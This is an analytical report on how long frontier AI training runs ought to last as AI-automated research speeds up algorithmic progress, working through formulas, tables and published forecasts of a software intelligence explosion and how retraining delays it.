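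GPT-5 shows that progress can continue when the compute in final runs doesn't grow. It very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's total development, including experiments, probably used more compute. OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, while the compute in the largest runs grew fivefold each year. A slowdown in the largest runs might therefore have only a modest effect on the best models.

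That may not last, because much of the recent gain came from expanding post-training, which started as a very small share of the total. Epoch AI cites an estimate that laboratories could increase post-training tenfold every four months, and expected in September 2025 that this could continue for little more than a year. Once post-training is as large as pre-training, tripling it doubles the compute needed for the whole run, and the length of the run and the size of the cluster become important again.

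## How the best length shrinks as AI research speeds up

If AI systems take over AI research, training methods could improve many times faster than they do now, and the best training run would shorten in proportion. A software intelligence explosion happens on fixed hardware, so the best length is L = 1/g_S, the same as for a cluster the developer already owns. That is 1.44 times the doubling time of training efficiency.

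### Run lengths after automation

Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025) simulates what happens after an AI company automates its own research. The company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking at 30 times human speed. Davidson and Houlden assume that software had recently been doubling every three months, and that automation makes it improve 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. At these rates, the formula gives a best run length of 4.3 months before automation, 2.2 months at 2x, 16 days at 8x and 4 days at 32x. The paper itself doesn't calculate run lengths.

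These figures are too short because of how Davidson and Houlden measure software progress. They count software as doubling when it improves by as much as having twice as many copies of the AI would. They estimate that training efficiency doubles every six months, but they count each of those doublings as two, because more efficient training also produces a more capable model. A longer run also produces a more capable model, so the second doubling gives a developer no extra reason to wait. The calculation should therefore use the six-month doubling time, which is 4x a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess of the same rate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

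A doubling time of six months may still be too short, because it includes gains from post-training methods, which a developer can choose late in a run. Davidson and Houlden started from an estimate of 8 or 9 months that excluded those methods. The table shows the best run length for each doubling time, calculated with this report's formula.

| Speed-up from automation | Their "software" (3 months) | All training methods (6 months) | Pre-training only (8 months) |
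|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 months | 8.7 months | 11.5 months |
| 2x | 2.2 months | 4.3 months | 5.8 months |
| 8x | 16 days | 33 days | 44 days |
| 32x | 4 days | 8 days | 11 days |

The last column assumes that automation speeds up pre-training research as much as other AI research. It may speed it up less, since Davidson and Houlden think that a shortage of computing for experiments holds back pre-training research much more than post-training research. In that case, the best runs would be longer than the table shows.

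Long training runs become very wasteful when progress speeds up sharply. With a six-month doubling time, a six-month run today reaches 94% of the maximum effective compute possible by its finishing date. If progress were 8x faster for those six months, the same run would reach only 6%.

A long run already under way when automation arrives may still be worth finishing. Suppose the doubling time suddenly drops from six months to about three weeks, an 8x speed-up. For about the first 2.6 months, the best model still comes from an 8.7-month run that began before the change, because methods haven't yet improved enough to make up for a much shorter training time. From then on, a 33-day run started after the change produces a better model.

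### Where the speed-up estimates come from

The range of 2x to 32x comes from several rough methods. In one survey, five AI researchers estimated how much automation would speed up overall AI progress. Their answers ranged from 2x to 20x, with a geometric mean of 5x. Davidson and Houlden converted this mean to a 10x speed-up in software, because they attribute half of recent progress to software and hold computing power constant. When the researchers separately estimated the gains from different sources, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the result was 28x.

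Another estimate uses interviews conducted for AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress. The researchers interviewed thought they would make progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. From this and other assumptions, the AI 2027 team calculated that automation would speed up software progress 21x, even though each AI researcher would have far less computing power.

In a simple economic model, AI research goes 15 times as fast with 30 times as many researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast. The extra researchers raise the pace only by a factor of 30^0.3 = 2.8, because they duplicate each other's work and share a fixed supply of computing for experiments. Faster thinking raises it by a further factor of 30^0.5 = 5.5, because it avoids the duplication but not the shortage of computing.

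Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8x, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found the easier improvements before full automation. The evidence is thin, consisting mostly of a few researchers' guesses and an assumed equation. This leaves the best run length very uncertain too, because it is inversely proportional to the speed-up, and a 16-fold range in the speed-up means a 16-fold range in the run length.

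### When the pace keeps rising

The table assumes a constant pace after automation, but the pace could keep rising because better software also means better AI researchers. Let S(t) be the efficiency of methods at time t, and suppose a run starts at s and ends at the deadline T. The fixed-deadline calculation still gives T − s = 1/g(s), where g(s) = S′(s) / S(s) is the growth rate on the day the run starts. Progress after that day doesn't affect the answer, because the run can't use it.

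Now suppose the pace doubles every time software doubles N times. The growth rate must then be proportional to S^(1/N), since N doublings multiply S by 2^N and the growth rate by 2. Writing k for the constant of proportionality,

S′ = k × S^(1 + 1/N)

The solution is

S(t) = C × (t* − t)^(−N)

where C is a constant and t* is the date at which the formula goes to infinity. Differentiating the logarithm gives g(t) = N / (t* − t), so the best run takes 1/N of the time left until t*:

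L = (t* − s) / N

If N is 5, the best run starting 100 days before t* takes 20 days. This can be checked in the table, which uses a deadline 80 days before t*. One unit of effective compute is a day's work with the methods available 100 days before t*.

| Days left until t* at the start | Length of run (days) | Efficiency of methods | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 40 | 0.40 | 16.1 |
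| 110 | 30 | 0.62 | 18.6 |
| 100 | 20 | 1.00 | 20.0 |
| 95 | 15 | 1.29 | 19.4 |
| 90 | 10 | 1.69 | 16.9 |
| 85 | 5 | 2.25 | 11.3 |

If a second run starts as soon as the first ends, it has 80 days left and should take 16 of them. The next should take about 13 days, and each later run should be a fifth shorter than the one before.

Davidson and Houlden roughly estimate that, when progress is accelerating, its pace doubles after every N = 5 doublings of software. N depends on r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, and each software doubling then produces 0.3 × (1 − 1/r) doublings of the pace, where 0.3 reflects the diminishing returns to adding researchers. They used r = 2.5, which gives 0.18, or one doubling of the pace for every 5.6 doublings of software. They describe 2.5 as close to their median for the accelerating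 cases, but the median of their chosen distribution in those cases is about 1.9, which makes N about 7. Their median for all cases is r = 1.2, which makes N 20.

The current growth rate alone determines the length of today's best run, so a higher N doesn't shorten it. N determines how quickly the best length shrinks after that. If the best run today is 20 days, t* is 100 days away when N is 5 and 400 days away when N is 20.

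N also has to be converted to the right units, because Davidson and Houlden count each doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of software. Their N of 5 therefore means training efficiency has to double only 2.5 times for the pace to double. The best run then takes 40% of the time left, or about 53% if only pre-training methods are locked in.

When N is 1 or less, the formula no longer gives a best length. Waiting a day improves methods by a fraction N / (t* − s) but shortens the run by a fraction 1 / (T − s). If the deadline comes before t*, T − s is less than t* − s, so the loss is larger than the gain and the developer should start at once. For example, suppose N is 1, t* is 100 days away and the deadline is in 80 days. Starting now gives 80 days of computing. Waiting 50 days doubles the efficiency of methods but leaves 30 days, equivalent to 60 at today's efficiency, because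 most of the improvement comes just before t*, too late for the run to use.

This case is closer than N = 5 makes it seem. If only 40% of the progress in training efficiency is locked in, the effective value of N falls from 2.5 to 1.

### When the acceleration fades

Software can't become infinitely efficient. Davidson and Houlden assume that it can improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after automation, and that r falls steadily as it approaches that limit. On their median assumptions, progress speeds up at first and starts to slow after a few orders of magnitude of improvement. The best run length would therefore reach a minimum and then rise.

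They also give a roughly 40% chance that r is below 1 from the beginning. In that case, automation would speed up progress once, and progress would then slow as improvements became harder to find. If r is 0.6, the doubling time doubles after every five doublings of software. After an 8x speed-up, the best run length would start at 33 days, reach 66 days about 12 weeks later and be about six months by the end of the first year.

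*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a rival forecast, also allows for both outcomes. Its results depend mainly on how quickly AI systems get better at choosing and interpreting experiments, rather than on past trends in efficiency. In some of its simulations, AI goes from matching the best human researchers to superintelligence within months. In others, the acceleration fades until the developer gets more computing power. The developer would then have less reason to rush a training run to keep up with new methods, and would again have reason to wait for new chips.

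### What stops runs from shrinking

Very short runs may not be able to use a whole cluster. Each update to the model's weights depends on the one before, so a developer can't do all the updates at once on different chips. It can divide the work of each update among many chips, but only up to a point. A short run also usually trains a smaller model, which is harder to spread over a large cluster. Once chips sit idle, shortening the run loses more computing than the formula assumes.

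Tests and safety checks also take time. They don't change the best training time at a given growth rate, because the developer can finish training earlier, but they limit how often a new model can start contributing to research. If checks take two weeks, an eight-day run produces a usable model only after 22 days. The developer could then save more time by cutting the checks than by shortening the run, so safety testing is an obvious target for cuts when developers are racing.

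Research may also speed up less than the number of AI researchers suggests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that it takes a long time to learn whether a new algorithm has improved a model. In a July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, Phil Trammell argues that even millions of AI researchers could be limited by the difficulty of dividing their work and combining the results. Either problem would keep g_S lower and the best run longer.

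### Evidence of acceleration in 2026

AI assistance had probably begun to speed up algorithmic progress by late 2026. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

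That conclusion relies partly on a capability index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

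Some of the increase over earlier estimates comes from including unreleased models. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic had first reported a speed-up of at least 1.5x that autumn, and then one of about 1.7x. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate to 1.9x.

If overall progress has doubled, algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast, because METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) puts the algorithmic speed-up at perhaps 2.5x to 3x, or 2x to 3x after allowing for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration. Researchers' work would have to speed up even more, perhaps tenfold, since they need compute for experiments and the easier ideas run out sooner. Anthropic staff informally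 reported a speed-up of about 12x.

Other measures show that AI is doing much more of the work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites Anthropic figures on how much of the company's research and development AI carried out while people gave it only broad oversight. That share was 1% in March 2026 and 26% in August. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. These figures are weaker evidence about run length, because more code doesn't necessarily make training more efficient. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also warns that Anthropic researchers probably overestimated AI's effect when they said earlier that it had made them four times as productive.

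Public records of algorithmic progress showed no clear acceleration by August 2026. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examined seven long-running efforts to make algorithms more efficient. In one of them, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, AI had contributed five improvements, but these made up a fairly small share of the total progress. Laboratories may be keeping their best discoveries secret, so this is only modest evidence against METR's estimate.

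The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more computing for experiments. Counting that growth separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. The best length of a run today depends only on how fast methods are improving, whatever the cause. But the cause matters for an explosion on fixed hardware, where computing for experiments can't grow.

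### What the evidence implies for runs now

The table converts METR's estimates into run lengths by assuming, as Davidson and Houlden do, that compute and software each used to supply half of AI progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, a 1.9x overall speed-up requires software to improve 2.8 times as fast as before, because the average of 1 and 2.8 is 1.9. The run lengths are for a developer that owns its cluster and whose locked-in methods used to improve 3x a year.

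| Overall speed-up | Basis | Speed-up in methods | Best run (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Earlier rate | 1x | 10.9 |
| 1.1x | Lowest of METR's analyses | 1.2x | 9.1 |
| 1.4x | All developers | 1.8x | 6.1 |
| 1.9x | Main estimate for Anthropic | 2.8x | 3.9 |
| 2.9x | Highest of METR's analyses | 4.8x | 2.3 |

The lower rows probably overstate the change, because they assume that pre-training methods have sped up as much as post-training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. Those fields are well suited to reinforcement learning because their answers are easy to check automatically. If all the extra progress came from methods that a developer can add after pre-training, the best pre-training run would still last 10.9 months.

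For a laboratory like Anthropic, the best length in late 2026 was therefore probably between 4 and 11 months. An outside analyst estimated that GPT-6 Astra's pre-training took six months. If OpenAI's methods were improving as fast as METR's main estimate for Anthropic, that would be longer than the optimum and would lose about 10% of the maximum effective compute. Epoch AI's trend in run lengths implies about 7.5 months for a model published in December 2026, which would lose 23%. Epoch AI projected that frontier runs would reach the limit in May 2027, but on the same assumption about OpenAI's methods they have already reached it, because faster research has lowered the limit.

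## How much retraining slows an acceleration

In a software intelligence explosion, a better AI system can speed up research only after a developer has trained it. The run length calculations in the previous section left this out because they took the rate of progress as given. If every new generation needs months of training, the acceleration might be slower or might not happen at all.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough research note by Tom Davidson, concludes that retraining would delay an acceleration but not prevent it. His simplest argument gives a delay of about 20%, but in his spreadsheet simulations the acceleration takes two to three and a half times as long.

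### Spending efficiency on shorter runs

Davidson divides AI progress into improving the software and training a new model with it. In early 2025, frontier training runs took about three months, and one to two years passed between frontier models. If research takes 12 months of each cycle and training takes 3, AI that made only the research eight times as fast would shorten the cycle from 15 months to 4.5, a speed-up of just 3.3x. The whole cycle would be eight times as fast only if training sped up by the same factor.

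When training efficiency doubles, a developer can train an equally capable model with half the compute, which takes half the time on the same cluster. However, a full-length run would have produced a more capable model.

The need to shorten training runs as progress speeds up adds one to N, the number of software doublings needed to double the pace of progress. At Davidson's estimate of N = 5, the first five doublings make the AI researchers good enough to double the pace of research, and a sixth halves the training time. The pace therefore doubles after every six doublings of software instead of every five, and the acceleration takes about 20% longer. In a very aggressive scenario with N = 1, the pace doubles after every two doublings, and the acceleration takes twice as long.

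In the wait calculation, the best run length on a fixed cluster is 1/g_S, so it also halves when the pace doubles. A developer that wanted the best possible model by a given date would shorten its runs anyway.

Adding one to N also guarantees that a best run length exists. The best run takes 1/N of the time left until the formula predicts infinite progress. This rule fails when N is 1 or less, because the run would take all of the remaining time or more. If every improvement needs retraining, N + 1, which is always above 1, replaces N. At N = 1, the best run then takes half of the remaining time.

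### Why 20% is probably too low

Davidson's argument leaves out that the sixth doubling uses up ideas, which makes later improvements harder to find even though the developer used the gain for speed. The growth model in Davidson and Houlden's later paper can include this effect, although they don't include it.

In that model, the pace of progress g is proportional to the amount of AI labour raised to a power p, for which the median estimate is 0.3. As methods improve, g also falls in proportion to S^(−β), where S is the efficiency of methods and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Without retraining, AI labour grows in proportion to S, so g is proportional to S^(p − β), and N = 1/(p − β).

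With retraining, AI labour depends on the effective compute of the latest model, which is S × L on a fixed cluster. If the developer always chooses the best run length, L = 1/g, and

g ∝ (S/g)^p × S^(−β)

Collecting the powers of g gives

g^(1 + p) ∝ S^(p − β)

Retraining increases N to N × (1 + p). With p = 0.3, N rises from 5 to 6.5, and the acceleration takes 30% longer. Retraining can't prevent the acceleration in this model, because g rises with S whenever p is larger than β, with or without retraining.

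Measuring software in Davidson and Houlden's units raises the estimate further. Halving a run uses up one doubling of training efficiency, which they count as two doublings of software, so N becomes N × (1 + 2p), which is 8 when N is 5. The table shows the effect on an acceleration that starts with software doubling once a month.

| Assumption | Software doublings needed to double the pace | Months until the formula goes to infinity |
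|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 5 | 7.2 |
| Davidson's argument | 6 | 8.7 |
| Ideas also get harder to find | 6.5 | 9.4 |
| A shorter run also costs two software doublings | 8 | 11.5 |

On these assumptions, retraining makes the acceleration take up to about 60% longer.

### The spreadsheet simulations

Davidson's spreadsheets start with a company that has just trained an AI system able to automate the company's research. The training run took 100 days and used 10²⁹ FLOP, about 200 times as much as Grok 4's training. The company then uses the same cluster to improve its AI further. In the version without retraining, all the compute goes to research, and every discovery improves the AI researchers at once. In the version with retraining, half the compute goes to research and half to continuously training the AI further, and discoveries help only by making that training more efficient.

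Continuous training improves the model slowly at first. After 60 days, methods are four times as efficient, but the model's effective training compute has grown only 1.6x, because most of it still comes from the original 100 days of training on the whole cluster. It reaches 2.5x its starting level after 100 days and 13x after 200. (The note's text gives 100x for day 200, but its table gives 13x.) The AI researchers become more productive in step with this total, so research is slow to accelerate.

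The table gives the number of months until capabilities go to infinity. The third column gives predictions from applying the N + 1 argument to the figures without retraining, and the last two give Davidson's results for first runs of different lengths.

| N | Without retraining | N + 1 argument | 30-day first run | 100-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 9.9 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 6.7 | 10 | 16 |
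| 2 | 3 | 4.5 | not reported | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The lower rows also start from a faster pace. With AI labour held fixed, software would double in 1.4 months in the top row and in half a month in the bottom row. Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within 10 months if the first run takes 100 days, but that this is much more plausible if runs have already shortened to a month or less.

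Davidson attributes the long delays to the length of the first run. In the simulations, research suddenly becomes about ten times as fast while the company still has a model from a 100-day run. The N + 1 argument assumes that runs have already been getting shorter as research sped up. If methods double in efficiency every month, the wait calculation gives a best length of 44 days, so a company that starts with 100-day runs is training for more than twice as long as it should.

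The way the simulations divide compute probably also explains much of the delay. Giving half the cluster to training doubles the time needed for the first doubling of cumulative research, from about 30 days to 60. If research stayed at half speed throughout, that alone would double the time to infinity, which would account for the entire delay in the 30-day case when N is 4.3 or 3. The size of this effect is uncertain, because Davidson also writes that software would initially double in 35 days in both versions if AI labour stayed fixed. But some of the delay comes from using chips for training, and shortening the runs wouldn't remove it.

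The simulations also assume that new training can be added to the existing model, although a new architecture would usually require starting again. On Davidson's figures, a fresh run that started on day 60 with half the cluster would need 50 days just to match the original model. By then, the continuously trained model would have more than 2.5 times the original's effective compute. Starting every model from scratch would presumably lengthen the delay. Davidson mentions that the researcher Ege Erdil built a version of the simulation that does this, but doesn't report its results.

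Which delay is more realistic depends on how suddenly automation arrives and whether developers shorten their training runs beforehand. In late 2026, there was no public sign that frontier runs were getting shorter as research sped up. If a laboratory automated research while still training for six months, as OpenAI may have done for GPT-6 Astra, its delay would be closer to the one in the simulations than to the one in the N + 1 argument, even if automation had been gradual.

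### Overlap, parallel training and instant gains

The N + 1 argument assumes that research and training happen one after the other. In practice, researchers keep working while a model trains, so each cycle is shorter than the argument assumes. The overlap doesn't remove the delay, because methods locked in at the start of a run can't be changed until the next one. The N × (1 + p) result already accounts for research that continues during training.

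The argument is too optimistic in assuming that a run with half the compute takes half the time. That holds only if the developer can keep the whole cluster busy on a smaller job, which becomes harder as runs get shorter. Davidson acknowledges that retraining could slow the acceleration much more if developers can't divide the work among enough chips.

Many improvements need no new training run, which shortens the delay. Developers can immediately apply better prompts, better tools and cheaper ways of running a model, and fine-tuning takes much less time than pre-training. In Davidson's two simulations, with N = 4.3 and a 100-day first run, the time to infinity is 8 months if every gain applies immediately and 27 months if none does, so it should be somewhere in between if only some do.

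In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) expect a training bottleneck to push researchers towards these quicker methods. Researchers might also find ways to modify parts of an existing model, or move to a kind of AI that needs little training. But improvements that leave the model unchanged may soon run out. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) describes an AI agent that repeatedly redesigns its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Each redesign might take only seconds, but Ord thinks such a loop is very unlikely to continue for long without a better model.

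### Efficiency gains that shrink with the run

A more serious objection is that some efficiency gains appear only in large runs. On a fixed cluster, a run an eighth as long uses an eighth of the FLOP. If a new method's advantage grows with the size of the run, as the Transformer's did in small experiments, a developer who shortens the run loses part of that advantage.

In those experiments, halving the compute would have reduced the Transformer's advantage over the older network by about a quarter. If the same were true of every new method, a developer would need about 1.4 doublings of efficiency, rather than one, to halve the length of a run. This is an extreme case, because few inventions' advantages have grown so quickly with scale.

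Scale could matter more for discovering new methods. Eth and Davidson point out that while hardware was growing, researchers could look for algorithms that worked only at sizes nobody had tried before. On a fixed cluster, that source of easy improvements disappears, so returns to research could diminish much more steeply.

Davidson and Houlden allow for this by reducing r, their measure of the returns to research, from 3 to 1.7. They base the reduction on two estimates of progress in image recognition. Training efficiency doubled every 9 months in one and every 16 months in the other, which measured progress at a fixed level of capability. After a further reduction for ideas that researchers will have used up by 2030, their median for r is 1.2.

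Their adjustment accounts for training runs that stop growing, but in an acceleration runs also shrink. If this shrinking reduced r by more than another 17%, r would fall below 1, and progress would slow down instead of accelerating. Scale dependence could therefore prevent a software intelligence explosion, whereas in the models above, training time only delays one.

The actual loss may be modest. Frontier training compute has recently grown 5x a year, so cutting a run to an eighth of its size would make it about as large as frontier runs were 15 months earlier. Researchers already have methods that work well at that scale. The loss would grow if the acceleration continued and runs became hundreds of times smaller.

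### Whether runs can keep getting shorter

An unlimited number of training runs can fit into a limited time if each is shorter than the last by a fixed percentage. If each run takes k times as long as the one before, with k below 1, the whole series takes 1/(1 − k) times as long as the first run. Eth and Davidson calculate that a series that starts with a two-month run takes 20 months when k is 0.9 and 8 months when k is 0.75. When N + 1 = 6, each run of the optimal length is a sixth shorter than the last, so k is about 0.83 and a series with the same two-month first run takes 12 months.

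To shorten training runs while still improving its models, a developer has to divide its efficiency gains between the two. In Eth and Davidson's example, training becomes 30 times as efficient, and the developer uses a factor of 3 to shorten the run and a factor of 10 to make the model more capable. They warn that if too much goes into shortening runs, the gains left for capability might be too small to keep research accelerating.

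Ord studied what happens if training runs can't keep getting shorter. Ord calls the time one round of the feedback loop takes the generation time, and proves that capability can become infinite by a particular date only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough. If there is a minimum generation time, only a finite number of rounds can happen by any date, and each adds a finite amount, however large, so capability stays finite.

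Even if training runs shrink towards zero, their total length can grow without limit. If the nth run takes 2/n months, the first ten take about 5.9 months and the first hundred about 10.4. Because the total never stops growing, there is no date by which an infinite number of runs would be complete. The total is finite when each run is shorter than the last by a fixed percentage, which meets Ord's condition and is why Eth and Davidson's totals are finite.

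Davidson's simulations go to infinity because they treat retraining as continuous, so each day's training improves the AI that does the next day's research. Ord thinks it very unlikely that developers could make generation times arbitrarily short. Under his preferred assumptions, growth would speed up while generation times were falling, then settle at a fast but steady exponential rate once those times reached their minimum. It would later level off as AI approached other limits.

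A minimum run length might not matter until late in the explosion. Suppose the first run takes 60 days, each later run is a sixth shorter, and no run can take less than a week. The developer reaches that limit after twelve runs, or about ten and a half months. If the pace of progress doubles with every six doublings of software, software has improved about 500,000-fold by then. Without the limit, the formula would go to infinity only about six weeks later.

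A short doubling time doesn't mean that generations are short, because each generation may be a larger improvement than the last. Ord therefore suggests that governments might require frontier laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, also finds that delay affects the speed of an acceleration but not whether it happens. In this model, better AI raises research productivity only after a delay τ, the time it takes for an improvement to reach a working successor. Progress amplifies itself if a ratio R is above 1. R, which is much like r in Davidson and Houlden's model, is the gain in research productivity from better AI divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. The delay doesn't appear in R, but it caps the growth rate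 of a small lead in capability at (ln R)/τ.

The lead can be multiplied by R at most once per development cycle. If R = 1.2, the lead grows by at most 20% per cycle. Over a year, that allows growth of 44% with six-month cycles, or about a tripling with two-month cycles. More compute or more researchers can bring growth closer to this maximum, but only a shorter cycle or a higher R can raise the maximum.

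### Training time in other forecasts

Davidson and Houlden tested the N + 1 argument in a variant of their main simulation, and it hardly changed the results.

| Amount of AI progress | Time taken | Probability without retraining | Probability with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 1 year or less | 56% | 57% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 1 year or less | 17% | 19% |
| At least 3 years' worth | 4 months or less | 41% | 41% |
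| At least 10 years' worth | 4 months or less | 12% | 14% |

The probabilities are slightly higher with retraining, although a delay should lower them. Random variation between simulations probably accounts for part of the difference. Retraining also slows any deceleration in the simulations, because a developer can lengthen its training runs again as progress slows and get more capable models. If the pace would otherwise halve after every five doublings of software, it halves after every six instead. This affects every simulation, because each one eventually decelerates.

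They also assume that their estimate of the initial speed-up from automation already accounts for training time. The variant therefore leaves out most of what delayed the explosion in Davidson's spreadsheets, where a company with a long first training run has to catch up with much faster research. If the surveyed researchers ignored training time when they estimated the speed-up, the initial pace would be too high, and the variant wouldn't correct it.

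The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* leaves out the delay between discovering a method and finishing a model that uses it. According to a summary of its equations in the discussion below the forecast, it multiplies training compute by current software efficiency to get the capability of the best AI. In the model, a new method therefore improves the AIs that do research as soon as it is discovered. The model also divides compute between training, experiments and automated coding in fixed proportions.

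One of its developers said in the same discussion that choosing the run length and the division of compute together "seems like a bit of a mess". The efficiency at the start of the run is probably what matters, so the answer would depend on decisions the simulated company had already made. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, wanted to think more about limits on the speed of sequential work. Leaving out a few months of training makes little difference to the model's slower scenarios, but it could make those in which superintelligence arrives within months much too fast.

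The earlier AI 2027 scenario counts training time, at least in principle. Its pace of AI progress rises from twice the normal speed to as much as 100 times. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* notes that this figure includes the time needed to train models. At 100 times the normal speed, a three-month run would have to finish in less than a day if run lengths fell in proportion.
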